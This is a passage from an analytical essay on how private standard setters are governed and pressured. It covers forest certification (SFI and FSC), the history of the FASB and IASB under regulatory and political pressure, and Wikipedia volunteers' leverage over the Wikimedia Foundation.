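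Lawson and Cashore's main case shows why the FSC had to care what companies thought. J.D. Irving, a family-owned company in New Brunswick, was one of the first large North American forest firms to back the FSC. It won certificates for land in New Brunswick in 1998 and Maine in 2000. The FSC then left the detailed rules to regional groups. In the American Northeast, the group agreed early on how it would make decisions, and its members got on fairly well. In Canada's Maritime provinces, many participants had fought Irving and the government over pesticide spraying for decades and felt that officials had always shut them out. They used the FSC to get the influence they had lacked elsewhere.

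Irving felt excluded and withdrew its support for the FSC in the Maritimes, but kept it in the Northeast. The company was the same and the forests were similar, so regional politics probably explain the difference. The case also bears out Bernstein and Cashore's test of what the losers of an argument do next. Irving left, and by the time SFI answered the Canadian complaint, it had a representative on SFI's board.

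Green building gave SFI another reason to resemble the FSC. Architects in the United States use LEED, the US Green Building Council's rating system, and for years LEED gave its certified-wood credit only for FSC wood. In 2009 a coalition complained that this was anticompetitive. According to *My Wood Is Greener Than Your Wood*, an article from the law firm Bean, Kinney & Korman, many people believed that SFI and other parts of the timber industry were behind the complaint. In 2010 a proposal to open the credit to other schemes failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed among the council's members. LEED recognised SFI through an alternative route in 2016, and its latest version accepts both SFI and PEFC.

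SFI had by then been formally independent for nine years, so a balanced board was not enough to win over the green builders quickly. The board may have helped eventually, since it is hard to argue for excluding a scheme as an industry front when companies hold only a third of its seats. But LEED's change could equally be due to persistent lobbying and the large amount of SFI wood on the market.

SFI copied the FSC's three sectors only on its board, where they cost the industry least. The current figures for the three schemes are:

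| Scheme | Certified forest | Board | Who approves major rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | 171.4 million hectares | 12 directors, four from each chamber | Members, voting in three chambers |
| SFI | 140 million hectares | 18 seats in three sectors; 16 directors named in July 2026 | The board |
| PEFC | Nearly 300 million hectares, including SFI's | Elected by the general assembly, with no fixed share for any group | National bodies and international stakeholder members |

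Adding these areas together would count some forests twice, because many hold both an FSC and a PEFC certificate. SFI's area has barely grown since December 2022, when SFI reported the same figure of 350 million acres, or 140 million hectares.

Most consumers who know SFI seem to trust it. SFI cites a 2024 survey in which 63 per cent of Americans had heard of it, up from 52 per cent in 2020, and 93 per cent of those trusted it. These figures are high for a label whose independence campaigners have long disputed, but most shoppers have probably never heard of the dispute. A more useful survey would measure how many people still trusted the label after learning who founded and funds it.

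## Three successive accounting standard setters in the United States

American accountants separated their rule-making board from their professional association in 1973, more than thirty years before SFI left its trade association. Since 1939, three successive private boards have written the accounting rules for American companies. The first two lost the support they needed, and the third, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), still writes them.

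### Why the rules stayed private

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed laws that required public companies to publish accounts checked by independent auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had power over accounting rules since 1934, but it has mostly let private boards write them.

*Establishing Financial Accounting Standards* (Wheat, Biegler and colleagues, 1972) explained why the SEC left accounting rules to the profession. The SEC's small accounting staff was busy with companies' filings, and the agency had little hope of getting money for a larger one. It also relied on auditors to protect investors, and its early leaders may have thought that accountants would take this work more seriously if they were responsible for improving the rules. Auditors generally followed the private rules without being forced to.

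The report acknowledged the case for a government board, which would answer to Congress and have no clients to please, but warned that such a board might give in more easily to political pressure. Oddly, its example was from 1971, when Congress intervened over the accounting for a tax credit and defeated a private board.

### Two boards of part-time volunteers

The first two boards were committees of the profession's main association, now called the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (the Institute).

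| | Committee on Accounting Procedure | Accounting Principles Board | FASB as founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1939–1959 | 1959–1973 | From 1973 |
| Members | About 20 | 18 to 21 | 7 |
| Other employment | Kept | Kept | Given up |
| Who chose them | The Institute | The Institute's president, with its directors' approval | Trustees elected by the Institute's directors |
| Who paid | The Institute and members' employers | The Institute and members' employers | Accounting firms and companies, through donations |

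The Committee on Accounting Procedure issued 51 bulletins in 20 years. It described methods that companies already used but rarely chose between them, so two similar companies could report quite different profits. Zeff (2001), in *The Work of the Special Committee on Research Program*, found that deep disagreements among several of the "Big Eight", the largest accounting firms, had hindered the committee. By the late 1950s, many accountants were complaining that investors could not compare companies.

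The Institute replaced the committee with the Accounting Principles Board, which was supposed to start from basic principles. In 1962 the new board rejected the research it had commissioned on those principles as too radical. It then dealt with problems one at a time, often because the SEC pressed it to.

All the board's members had to belong to the Institute. In early 1972, 14 of the 18 worked in accounting firms, and each of the Big Eight had a partner on the board. Most members spent between half and two-thirds of their time on board work, and the Institute did not pay them for it. Wheat and colleagues put the full cost at about $2.8 million a year. Members' employers bore $2.1 million of that, so accounting firms were in effect paying their partners to vote on rules for the firms' own clients.

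The board was also slow. It took more than ten years to get from the first research on company mergers to a rule. Its chairman, Philip Defliese, said that in 12 years it had produced "four statements, 21 opinions, and a thousand critics".

### The investment credit dispute

The board's weakness had been obvious since its second opinion, in 1962. That year the Kennedy administration introduced a tax credit for companies that bought new equipment. A company that bought a $1 million machine with a ten-year life and received a 7 per cent credit could add the whole $70,000 to its profit in the first year, or $7,000 a year for ten years. The total was the same, but the first method made the company look more profitable straight away.

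In December 1962 the board required companies to spread the credit. Fourteen of its 20 members voted in favour, the fewest that its two-thirds rule allowed. Four of the dissenters came from Big Eight firms, and three of those firms announced that they would not follow the rule, according to the SEC Historical Society. Government officials and companies complained that businesses would buy less equipment if they could not report the benefit at once.

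The SEC gave way in January 1963 and accepted both methods in its *Accounting Series Release No. 096* (1963). The board did the same in March 1964. Leonard Spacek, a board member from the Big Eight firm Arthur Andersen, protested that neither the board nor the SEC had expressed any concern for investors. The board tried again in 1967 and 1971, but Congress then gave companies the right to choose their method.

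The firms could refuse because the board had no way to make them comply. Until October 1964, the Institute did not ask auditors to ensure that departures from the board's rules were disclosed. After that, an auditor could still approve a different method if it had "substantial authoritative support". The board therefore depended on the support of the Big Eight and the SEC, and it lost both within weeks. The SEC overrode the board again in 1965, on a question about taxes and instalment sales (Zeff, 2007, *SEC preempts the Accounting Principles Board in 1965*).

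### What the Wheat Committee changed

In March 1971, after several years of criticism, the Institute appointed a committee under Francis Wheat, a lawyer and former SEC commissioner. The other six members were three partners in accounting firms, an investment banker, a finance executive from General Motors and an accounting professor. Some large firms also wanted change. Touche Ross, one of the Big Eight, supported a small, full-time board at the committee's hearings.

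A year later the committee proposed the FASB, with seven salaried members who would give up all other business ties. It thought pressure from a member's partners might be a greater danger than pressure from clients, and that even a mistaken belief that members were biased would weaken the board. Three of the seven would not have to be certified accountants, so company executives could serve. One critic compared this to letting a batter call balls and strikes. The committee answered that a batter could reasonably have some say in writing the rules.

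A separate Financial Accounting Foundation would appoint the members and raise the money. The committee expected the new system to cost $2.5 million to $3 million a year, about the same as the old one. But the firms would now contribute through the foundation instead of paying for their own partners to sit on the board.

Full-time membership shifted power because firms no longer employed any of the voting members. The foundation shifted power much less. Its nine trustees were the Institute's president and eight people the Institute's directors elected, four of them from lists supplied by other organisations. Four of the seven FASB members had to come from accounting practice, and a rule needed five votes, so those four could block any rule by voting together. The committee wanted this "organizational interlock" because auditors would have to enforce the rules, and it doubted they would do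 so for a board they did not feel was theirs.

The new board also had support that its predecessor lacked. The Institute's ethics code now barred auditors from approving accounts that broke FASB rules, except in unusual circumstances. In December 1973 the SEC said it would presume that such accounts were unacceptable. These two decisions may have strengthened the FASB as much as its new membership did, because they made it much harder for three firms to ignore a rule.

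The SEC could still decline to enforce a FASB standard. In 1977 the FASB required oil and gas companies to use a single method of accounting for exploration costs. Many small producers objected, and in 1978 the SEC refused to impose the rule on them. The FASB suspended most of the rule the following year.

### The Metcalf report

The strongest attack on the new structure came from the staff of the Senate Subcommittee on Reports, Accounting and Management, chaired by Lee Metcalf. The subcommittee's *Summary of The Accounting Establishment* (1976) argued that the Big Eight controlled the Institute, which controlled the foundation, which controlled the FASB. The full study recommended that the government write the rules itself.

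The staff had good evidence about appointments and money. Only the Institute's directors could elect or remove trustees. Eight of the nine trustees and six of the seven FASB members belonged to the Institute, and three of the FASB members had come from Big Eight firms. In 1975 the FASB received $4.1 million in donations. Each of the Big Eight firms gave $200,000, which together made up 39 per cent of the total, and companies gave another 47 per cent. One FASB member had recently resigned early to return to his old firm.

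The foundation replied in its *Statement of Position on Study Entitled "The Accounting Establishment"* (1977). FASB staff had examined how the foundation's sponsors, the 15 largest accounting firms, academics and several hundred large companies had commented on eight major proposals. The big firms often disagreed with each other and with their clients, and users of accounts, such as financial analysts, seemed to support the FASB most consistently.

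This is fair evidence against the idea that the Big Eight acted together, but weaker evidence of independence, because the FASB's own staff chose the proposals and the issues to compare. Firms that disagreed about leases could also have shared an interest in keeping the government out of standard setting and in having people like themselves on the board.

The foundation conceded more in its reform plans than in its arguments. It proposed to give all six sponsoring organisations an equal say in electing the trustees, drop the rule that four FASB members must come from accounting practice, and cap each donor at $50,000 or 1 per cent of the FASB's expenses, whichever was less. The main changes went ahead, and the subcommittee's final report left rule-making in private hands. The foundation shared power when it faced a credible threat of replacement, as Black's theory of resistance would predict.

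### Stock options and the end of donations

The FASB's next big test was a dispute with companies over stock options. A stock option lets an employee buy the company's shares later at a price fixed when the option is granted. Companies usually reported no cost when they granted options, even if the options were worth millions. In 1993 the FASB proposed that companies deduct the options' estimated value from profit.

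Companies, especially in technology, fought the proposal, as did the largest accounting firms. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging the FASB to drop it. A separate bill would have required the SEC to approve every new FASB rule. The FASB retreated, and from 1995 companies could report the cost in a footnote instead.

The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom changed the politics of accounting for stock options. In 2004 the FASB required companies to deduct the cost of options from their earnings. The House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 to restrict the rule, but the Senate did not take up the bill, and the rule stood.

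The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ended the FASB's need for donations by letting a recognised standard setter charge public companies a compulsory fee. The Financial Accounting Foundation prepares the FASB's budget, the SEC reviews the fee, and each company pays an amount based on its market value. The fee cannot exceed the expenses that the law allows the standard setter to recover. In April 2003 the SEC (2003) recognised the FASB under the Act, but noted that the SEC could still write accounting rules itself or recognise other private bodies.

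The fee removed one source of pressure, because a company that disliked a rule could no longer stop paying. The fee may have helped the FASB hold firm in 2004, but the scandals also helped, by making it embarrassing to campaign for weaker accounting. The fee also made the FASB more dependent on the SEC, which now reviewed its funding as well as its rules.

### Three weeks in 2009

During the financial crisis, banks opposed the FASB because its rules required them to value many investments at current market prices. If a bank had bought a bond for $100 and expected to collect $90, but could sell it for only $50 in a panic, it might have to report the bond at $50. Banks argued that this exaggerated their losses and made the crisis worse. Many investors thought the market prices reflected losses that the banks did not want to admit.

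In October 2008 Congress reaffirmed the SEC's power to suspend the rules, but the SEC's staff advised against doing so. On 12 March 2009 members of a House subcommittee told the FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to act within three weeks or Congress would. The FASB published proposals within days, allowed about two weeks for comments and approved changes on 2 April. The changes gave banks more room to use their own estimates when markets were inactive, and let them keep part of some losses out of their reported profits. The second change passed by three votes to two.

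There was a reasonable technical case for some of this, since a forced-sale price can be a poor guide to value. But Congress set the timetable, and two weeks was very little time for due process on such a contested subject. Compulsory funding did not protect the FASB from politicians who could change the law.

### Did firms and companies keep control through the foundation?

In the early years, the Institute certainly had the power to choose the people who chose the board. Its formal control then slowly shrank. Polley, the foundation's chief executive, recounts in the history *From the President's Desk* that in 1996 SEC chairman Arthur Levitt called for a majority of trustees with strong public service backgrounds. The trustees added seats for investors and the public and cut those for companies and auditors, but outside organisations could still nominate a majority. The trustees did not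 take the final decision on all appointments themselves until 2008.

The trustees also control the voting rule. The FASB had moved to a simple majority in the late 1970s, but around 1990, after complaints from company executives, the trustees restored the requirement for five votes out of seven. The requirement made new accounting rules harder to pass and lasted until 2002. Its restoration is probably the best evidence that companies gained influence through the foundation.

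The fight over stock options is evidence that companies did not control the FASB through its appointments, since they needed 88 senators to stop it. Companies in 1994 and banks in 2009 exerted their influence mainly through Congress. The foundation may have a subtler effect by choosing members who see accounting as firms and companies do, which statistical studies of members' backgrounds could test.

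Recent appointees still come largely from accounting firms and large companies. Richard Jones, who chairs the FASB, came from EY. Hillary Salo, formerly of KPMG, will succeed him on 1 July 2027 (Cohn, 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*). In November 2026 the trustees appointed a Disney executive, Brent Woodford, to the board (Umesh, 2026, *FAF appoints Disney executive Brent Woodford to FASB*). These appointees know the subject and must leave their employers to serve, but investors, whom the rules are meant to benefit, have no vote on who is appointed.

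The SEC still has more power than the FASB. In July 2026, Jones was planning for the likelihood that companies would be allowed to report every six months instead of every quarter (Cohn, 2026, *FASB chair plans for new standards, semiannual reporting*). The FASB can adapt its standards to that change, but the SEC decides how often public companies must report.

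## The international accounting board and its public overseers

A single regulator backs the FASB, while the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes rules for companies in more than 140 jurisdictions. Until 2009, no public authority had a formal role in choosing the people who ran the IASB, but the European Union could refuse its standards. In October 2008, the threat of a refusal led the IASB to change a rule in less than a week.

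### Experts or representatives

In June 1973 accounting bodies from nine countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in London. Each country had one vote and sent a delegation of part-time volunteers. The accounting bodies promised to do their best to get the standards used in their own countries, but few had the power to do it. To get enough votes for a standard, the committee often let companies choose between accounting methods, as the first American committee had done.

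The committee got its chance to matter in 1995, when the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of stock market regulators, offered to consider recommending its standards for companies that list their shares abroad, once a core set was complete. The last core standard, IAS 39, which covers financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives, only just passed in December 1998. According to Lagneau-Ymonet and Quack, in *What’s the Problem*, 12 delegations voted in favour, Australia voted against, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained.

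By then the committee was discussing its own replacement. A working party proposed that a small technical group should write the standards and a larger board of national representatives should approve them. Many Europeans liked this because countries expected to adopt the standards would vote on them. The SEC and the FASB wanted one small board of full-time experts because they feared that national representatives would bargain for their own countries' companies. The Europeans feared that independent experts would not be accountable to anyone.

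The American side won. Black's account of resistance suggests this was because the committee wanted access to the New York market, which only the SEC could grant. The accounting bodies approved the new constitution in May 2000 and gave up their votes on standards.

SEC chairman Arthur Levitt led the committee that chose the first 19 trustees of a new foundation. The trustees raised the money and appointed the 14 members of the IASB, 12 of them full-time. They also chose their own successors. The structure resembled the FASB's, but no regulator backed it. The constitution ruled out choosing board members by geography, although the trustees had to prevent any one region from dominating. Most of the first members came from English-speaking countries.

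### What the European mandate changed

In June 2000, less than a month after the accounting bodies' vote, the European Commission announced that it wanted all listed companies in the EU to use the international standards. The requirement took effect in January 2005 and covered about 7,000 companies. The board's designers had planned for standards that regulators might accept from foreign companies. The board was now in effect writing company law for most of Europe, and European governments had no say in choosing its trustees. Lagneau-Ymonet and Quack traced the debate about the board's political accountability to the EU's decision to require the standards.

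The EU kept the power to review each standard through a process called endorsement. A private advisory group gives technical advice, the member states vote, and the European Parliament can object before the Commission makes the standard binding. The EU can also "carve out" a passage and adopt the rest of the standard.

The EU used this power almost at once. Continental European banks strongly opposed IAS 39, so the EU first delayed the standard and then adopted it without two passages. One concerned the option to value more items at market prices, and the other hedges, the contracts that banks use to offset risks such as changing interest rates. The IASB rewrote the first passage and the EU accepted the new version in 2005, but it continued to leave out the second.

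With a carve-out, European companies' accounts differ from everyone else's, and the IASB loses the single worldwide standard it exists to set. The board had more to lose, because at the time it would have had few large markets without Europe.

### October 2008

IAS 39 required banks to sort their assets into categories. Banks reported assets held for trading at fair value, usually the market price, and any fall in that value immediately reduced their profit. They reported ordinary loans at amortised cost, which was roughly what they had paid, adjusted for interest, repayments and borrowers who were unlikely to pay. Banks could not later move an asset out of the trading category, because doing so could have hidden a loss.

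From the summer of 2007, trading in many mortgage-related investments largely stopped, and banks reported heavy losses on them. American and European banks lobbied for looser accounting rules. The IASB and the FASB refused, arguing that accounts were supposed to show where a bank's risk management had failed.

Regulators at first mostly agreed with the boards. In April 2008 the Financial Stability Forum, a group of financial authorities, asked for better guidance on valuing assets that nobody was trading. Lagneau-Ymonet and Quack noted that the Forum's report did not mention that fair value might deepen a crisis by making banks cut their lending as prices fell. IOSCO acknowledged that danger a month later, but it too asked for guidance and training.

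The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September. European banks complained that American rules let their competitors reclassify assets in rare circumstances. On 7 October the EU's finance ministers demanded the same freedom in time for the third-quarter results, and the Commission prepared to suspend the relevant part of IAS 39 in Europe if the board did not act.

The trustees, meeting in Beijing that week, allowed the board to skip its usual consultation. On 13 October the board approved an amendment by 11 votes to 2, without publishing a draft or inviting comments. The EU endorsed it two days later.

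Banks could also apply the amendment retroactively. Suppose a bank held a bond for trading that was worth €90 on 1 July and €70 on 30 September. Under the old rule, it would report a €20 loss for the quarter. Under the amendment, if it acted before 1 November, it could treat the bond as having left the trading category on 1 July at €90. It would then leave the €20 loss out of its profits, unless the borrower looked unlikely to pay. Deutsche Bank avoided more than €800 million of write-downs this way and reported a profit for the quarter.

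The board had a reasonable defence. The change brought its rule closer to the American one, and banks had to disclose in the notes to their accounts which assets they had moved and the losses they would otherwise have reported. A European carve-out might not have required those disclosures. But due process is supposed to protect a standard setter from this kind of pressure, and the trustees, whose job included defending it, waived it within days. The FASB still invited comments when Congress threatened it in 2009.

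The Commission asked for further changes at the end of October. This time the board held public round tables first.

### The Monitoring Board

In November 2008 the leaders of the G20 called for a review of the IASB's membership and for an "appropriate relationship" between the board and public authorities. According to the IASC Foundation (2009), as the IASB's parent was then called, the trustees had already concluded in a 2007 strategy review that the board needed more public accountability to become the world's standard setter. The SEC, the European Commission, IOSCO and Japan's Financial Services Agency issued a joint statement on the subject in November 2007. The trustees published proposals in July 2008 and received 72 comment letters. The financial crisis made the redesign urgent, but the trustees had drafted it earlier, after consulting the authorities that stood to gain from it.

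The Monitoring Board was established on 1 February 2009. The same four authorities filled its five seats because IOSCO held two, one for its Technical Committee, which represented the major markets, and one for its Emerging Markets Committee. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision could attend and speak but not vote. The July proposal had also included the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, but the trustees dropped them because neither organisation had formal authority over company accounts.

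The Monitoring Board must approve every trustee's appointment and reappointment. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a candidate. The trustees send it a written report each year. The Monitoring Board can also call the trustees and the IASB's chair to meetings and refer accounting problems to them.

The Monitoring Board cannot appoint members of the IASB or change a standard. If the IASB declines to take up a problem that the Monitoring Board has referred, the trustees must ask it to make reasonable efforts and to explain its position, according to IAS Plus' *Monitoring Board*. The authorities on the Monitoring Board approve the trustees, who appoint the IASB's members, but this gives them much less power over the IASB than the SEC has over the FASB. As a group, they provide only a partial public check, although each can still refuse the standards in its own market.

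The trustees also decided to enlarge the IASB from 14 members to 16 by July 2012. According to the IASC Foundation's *Trustees enhance public accountability through new Monitoring Board* (2009), Asia and Oceania, Europe and North America would normally have four members each, and Africa and South America one each. The other two could come from anywhere. Professional competence remained the main qualification, and members still did not represent their countries. But the trustees deleted the sentence that had ruled out selection by geography, which restored part of what supporters of national representation had lost in 2000.

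A standard now needed ten votes out of 16 instead of nine out of 14. Four members from one region could not block it alone.

### Accountable to whom?

The trustees argued that countries adopting the standards were handing law-making power to a private body with no formal tie to any public institution. National standard setters usually had such a tie, and the Monitoring Board would create a similar one internationally. The IASB would stay independent because the authorities would deal with the trustees and would not control its technical decisions. Most people who wrote in supported some kind of monitoring body.

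Nicolas Véron, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, objected that the new structure left out investors. Several investor groups had asked for seats on the Monitoring Board. The trustees replied that only public authorities could belong. They promised to look for more investors to serve as trustees and IASB members, and gave eight investment organisations places on an advisory council that has no vote.

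Véron's objection is a good one, because the October 2008 amendment had just taken losses out of banks' reported profits at the request of banks and governments, and no investor body had any power to stop it. The trustees could answer that protecting investors is the main job of securities regulators such as the SEC, but this is less true of the European Commission, which had threatened the carve-out. A seat for investors would also have raised problems, since someone would have had to decide whether it should go to a pension fund, a bank's trading desk or a person with a few shares.

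Others thought the changes did not go far enough. In April 2008 the European Parliament had complained that the IASB was a private body outside the control of any elected parliament, and this remained true after the changes. The United States and Japan each had a seat on the Monitoring Board, although neither required its companies to use the IASB's standards. Emerging economies shared a single seat through IOSCO. Some commenters feared that industrialised English-speaking countries would remain dominant. The Monitoring Board added the securities regulators of Brazil and South Korea in 2014 and China's finance ministry in 2016.

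Many of the letters raised the opposite worry, that authorities under political pressure would now politicise the standards. For that reason, a small minority opposed having any monitoring body.

So far, the best-documented political interventions have bypassed the Monitoring Board. The EU continued to use its endorsement process, which the redesign did not change. Because endorsement lets it refuse a standard outright, the EU has little need to work through the Monitoring Board, which can only ask questions. The IASB published the first part of IFRS 9, the replacement for IAS 39, in November 2009, but the EU did not adopt the standard until 2016. In 2021, the EU let insurers opt out of one requirement in a new standard on insurance contracts.

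Influence through appointments is harder to detect, because if the Monitoring Board ever discouraged a candidate for trustee, it probably did so before anyone made the name public. Hans Hoogervorst, a Dutch regulator and former finance minister, was chairing the Monitoring Board when the trustees chose him as the IASB's next chair, a post he took up in 2011. He was not an accountant. The trustees may simply have wanted someone who could deal with governments after the 2008 financial crisis, but the choice suggests how close the Monitoring Board had become to the bodies it oversaw.

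### A second board, for sustainability

The next redesign added the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes standards for what companies tell investors about climate change and other sustainability risks. The trustees of what was by then the IFRS Foundation announced the board in November 2021, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. They had consulted twice, and during the second round a comment in World Accounting Report's *Proposed changes to IFRS Foundation Constitution* called it extremely unlikely that they would decide against the plan at that stage.

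Mahoney and Thelen would call adding a second board alongside the IASB layering. The IASB kept its seats and votes, and the same trustees took charge of both boards under the same Monitoring Board. But the trustees now had to raise money for two boards, and the new one had political enemies that the IASB did not.

By August 2026 more than 45 jurisdictions were using the ISSB's standards in some form, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Trustees announce five year plan* (2026). The European Union, whose mandate had made the IASB powerful, chose to write its own sustainability standards. The EU asks for "double materiality", meaning that companies report both how sustainability problems affect their finances and how their business affects people and the environment. The ISSB asks only for information that matters to investors. It has kept an office in Frankfurt to deal with the EU, so it has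 not given up on bringing the two sets of standards closer together.

### Who pays, and the American threat

In 2009 the trustees wanted each major economy to pay in proportion to its GDP, under a system with enough pressure to "make free riding very difficult". The agreement that set up the Monitoring Board also supported non-voluntary funding. Seventeen years later the foundation still had no equivalent of the FASB's compulsory fee. Lugo (2026) reported in *Outlook 2026* that only about a quarter of the jurisdictions using the accounting standards contributed anything. This is consistent with Olson's argument about free riding, since a country can adopt the standards whether or not it pays for them.

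The IFRS Foundation relies on contributions from governments, companies and large accounting firms, and on its own earnings. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* mentions fears that the funders could influence the standards. The foundation lost £1.6 million in 2024. It returned to a pre-tax surplus of £1.7 million in 2025 on income of £66 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026). To return to surplus, it cut staff costs by 15 per cent. The foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its reserves at £49 million.

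These weaknesses exposed the IASB to pressure from the SEC. Since 2007 the SEC had let foreign companies listed in the United States use the IASB's standards without restating their results under American rules. In September 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, who had voted for that decision as a commissioner, said in Paris that the decision had rested partly on the IASB having stable funding. He warned that the SEC might have to review it if the IASB did not get full and stable funding. He also said that accounting standards must not become a "backdoor" for political or social agendas.

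The threat was serious because it might force many foreign companies using the IASB's standards to prepare a second set of figures or leave the American market. The SEC (2025) estimated that foreign companies listed in the United States were worth over $14 trillion, and that those using the IASB's standards made up about 75 per cent of that value. The foundation replied that it funded its two boards separately and that neither board's standards imposed requirements on the other's.

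*Fresh eyes at the SEC or kill the ISSB or else* (2025), a post on the accounting blog Disclosure Hub, dismissed the concern about funding as a pretext for hostility to the ISSB. Atkins's speech gives this some support, because he contrasted financial accounting with "specious and speculative issues". But the IASB's funding was fragile, and the SEC's chief accountant repeated the warning in December in much less combative language.

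Although the SEC had a seat on the Monitoring Board throughout, Atkins applied pressure much as the EU had in 2008, by publicly threatening to withdraw acceptance of the standards in his own market.

In August 2026 the trustees approved a separate five-year funding plan for each board. Philanthropies, governments and other contributors had committed enough to fund the ISSB to 2031, and it will open a new seat in Geneva in 2027. The IASB's funding is less secure, although Atkins had asked the foundation to put accounting first. The trustees want contributions from every jurisdiction that has adopted the IASB's standards, more money from companies and investors that benefit from them, and more income from licences. In the meantime the IASB can draw on its reserves. Moving money to it from the ISSB would be difficult, because many of the ISSB's donors gave specifically for that board's work.

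### Smaller boards

To save money, the trustees decided in 2025 to shrink both boards gradually from 14 members to ten. In August 2026 the IFRS Foundation (2026) published the constitutional changes this would require and took comments until 16 November. The table shows how the IASB's regional seats have changed and what the trustees want for each board.

| Region | IASB, under the 2009 changes | IASB, current rules | Proposed for each board |
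|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Oceania | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Europe | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Americas | 5 (4 North, 1 South) | 4 | 2 |
| Africa | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any region | 2 | 1 | The rest |
| Total | 16 | 14 | 8 to 12 |

On a board of ten, three members, including the chair, could come from anywhere. The trustees would then choose 30 per cent of the IASB without a regional quota, compared with 7 per cent under the current rules, though they would still have to avoid an overall imbalance. They could also vary each board's size between eight and 12 without amending the constitution again. They acknowledged that fewer countries would probably have a national on each board, and suggested looking at the two boards together, along with the advisory bodies.

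The trustees also proposed changing the voting rule. Under the existing constitution, a board of ten needs eight votes to issue a standard, so three members can block it. The proposal would require a simple majority plus one, or seven votes out of ten, so blocking a standard would take four members. The trustees presented this as keeping the threshold that already applies to larger boards, and it is the same rule, since a board of 14 needs nine votes.

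The trustees also exercised their power over the IASB by choosing its chair. They did not renew Andreas Barckow's term, which ended in June 2026, and a spokesperson told Lugo that board appointments were confidential. Sam Woods, former head of Britain's banking supervisor, took over on 1 October, according to ESG Post's *IFRS Foundation appoints Steven Maijoor and Sam Woods to top leadership roles*. The Monitoring Board had no vote on Woods, but it approved Steven Maijoor, a Dutch central banker and former head of the EU's securities regulator, as the trustees' next chair (IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board, 2026). Maijoor has been a trustee since 2023 and becomes chair in January 2027.

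## Wikipedia's volunteers and the Wikimedia Foundation

Wikipedia's volunteers can pressure the Wikimedia Foundation by threatening to stop writing the encyclopedia that donors give it money for, much as governments can pressure the IASB by threatening to refuse its standards. Volunteers can't vote the foundation's trustees out, because it has no members and its election results are officially only recommendations to the board. They have made the foundation reverse several decisions, but in 2024 the trustees refused a redesign that would have given volunteers a permanent share of the foundation's power.

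### Who decides what

Each language edition of Wikipedia is a separate project, and its volunteers write its articles and most of its rules. They usually settle arguments by consensus. Editors who disagree about an article discuss it on a page attached to the article, and if they can't agree, they can open a "request for comment" to bring in other editors. An experienced editor closes the discussion by judging which side argued better from existing policy. The number of editors on each side matters but doesn't decide the outcome.

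Editors choose fellow editors as administrators, who can block accounts, delete pages and lock articles. Several of the larger editions also elect an arbitration committee to deal with misconduct that others have failed to resolve. English Wikipedia's committee, which has existed since 2004, can ban editors and remove administrators, but it doesn't decide what articles say.

Even a founder is subject to these rules. In June 2026 English Wikipedia's volunteers banned Larry Sanger, who helped start the site, after concluding that he had canvassed for support outside Wikipedia and was not there to build an encyclopedia. The ban did not need the foundation's approval. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026), a report in the volunteers' newspaper, the Signpost, describes an argument over procedure, in which a second administrator reinstated the ban after a ten-hour interval,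 once the discussion had run long enough.

Consensus works less well for changing the rules. In an essay in the same issue as the report by Bri and colleagues, the Dutch editor Lodewijk wrote that many policies date from the early 2000s because it is easier to add a rule than to rethink one. A turnout of 150 editors on English Wikipedia, or 50 on the Dutch edition, counts as meaningful. The discussions are so long that people with a lot of spare time probably have the most influence.

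The foundation owns the servers and trademarks, employs the staff, sets the terms of use and raises most of the money. *Wikimedia community votes to ratify Movement Charter* (Bri, Bluerasberry and Kolbe, 2024) put its latest annual revenue at $180 million. The foundation can also close projects. In 2026, its trustees decided to close Wikinews, a site for volunteer journalism (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026).

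Affiliates are a third group. They range from Wikimedia Deutschland, a German association with a large staff, to informal clubs of a few editors. Many depend on the foundation for grants.

### What volunteers can withhold

Anyone may copy Wikipedia's text and the software that runs it, so unhappy editors can "fork" the project, or copy it and continue it elsewhere. In February 2002 most of the Spanish edition's active editors did this after Sanger mentioned that the site might carry advertising. Their fork, Enciclopedia Libre, had more articles than Spanish Wikipedia until 2004. Wikipedia never carried advertising, and the Spanish editors' departure may be part of the reason.

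The foundation has also gained from a fork. In 2012 many volunteers at Wikitravel, a company-owned travel guide, moved their work to Wikivoyage, a new site that the foundation agreed to host.

Forking is much harder now. Editors could copy every article in English Wikipedia, but they could not take its name, its search ranking or its donors. A more realistic threat is that editors stop working, particularly administrators, who deal with vandalism every day and could not easily be replaced by the foundation's staff.

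The foundation has sometimes overestimated how much volunteers would put up with. In 2014 German Wikipedia's editors voted to turn off a new image viewer by default. When an administrator tried to do so, the foundation created "superprotect", a level of page protection that only its staff could override. It removed superprotect in November 2015, after more than a year of protest. In June 2025 it paused a planned trial of AI-written article summaries soon after English Wikipedia's editors objected, even though only readers who opted in would have seen them.

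### How trustees get their seats

The first board, in 2003, consisted of Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales and two of his business associates. Volunteers elected two more trustees in 2004. The foundation's original bylaws provided for members, but the board eliminated membership in 2006. Like ICANN's voters in 2000, Wikipedia's volunteers could take part in elections but did not have the legal rights of members.

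In December 2020 the trustees also removed the guarantee of a community vote from the bylaws, requiring only a "Community and/or Affiliate nomination process" instead (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, *The election that isn't*, 2025). The draft dropped a rule that trustees chosen by volunteers and affiliates must form a majority, not counting Wales's own seat. After much debate, the board added a narrower version that applies only when it appoints a new trustee itself. Wales had said he would support only a text that explicitly included community voting, but the final vote was unanimous.

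The board now has 12 trustees. It appoints five for their expertise, reserves one seat for Wales, and fills six through the community process. Affiliates used to choose two of those six. Since 2022 they have instead helped shorten the candidate list when it is long, and volunteers have then voted on all the community seats.

### The removal of James Heilman

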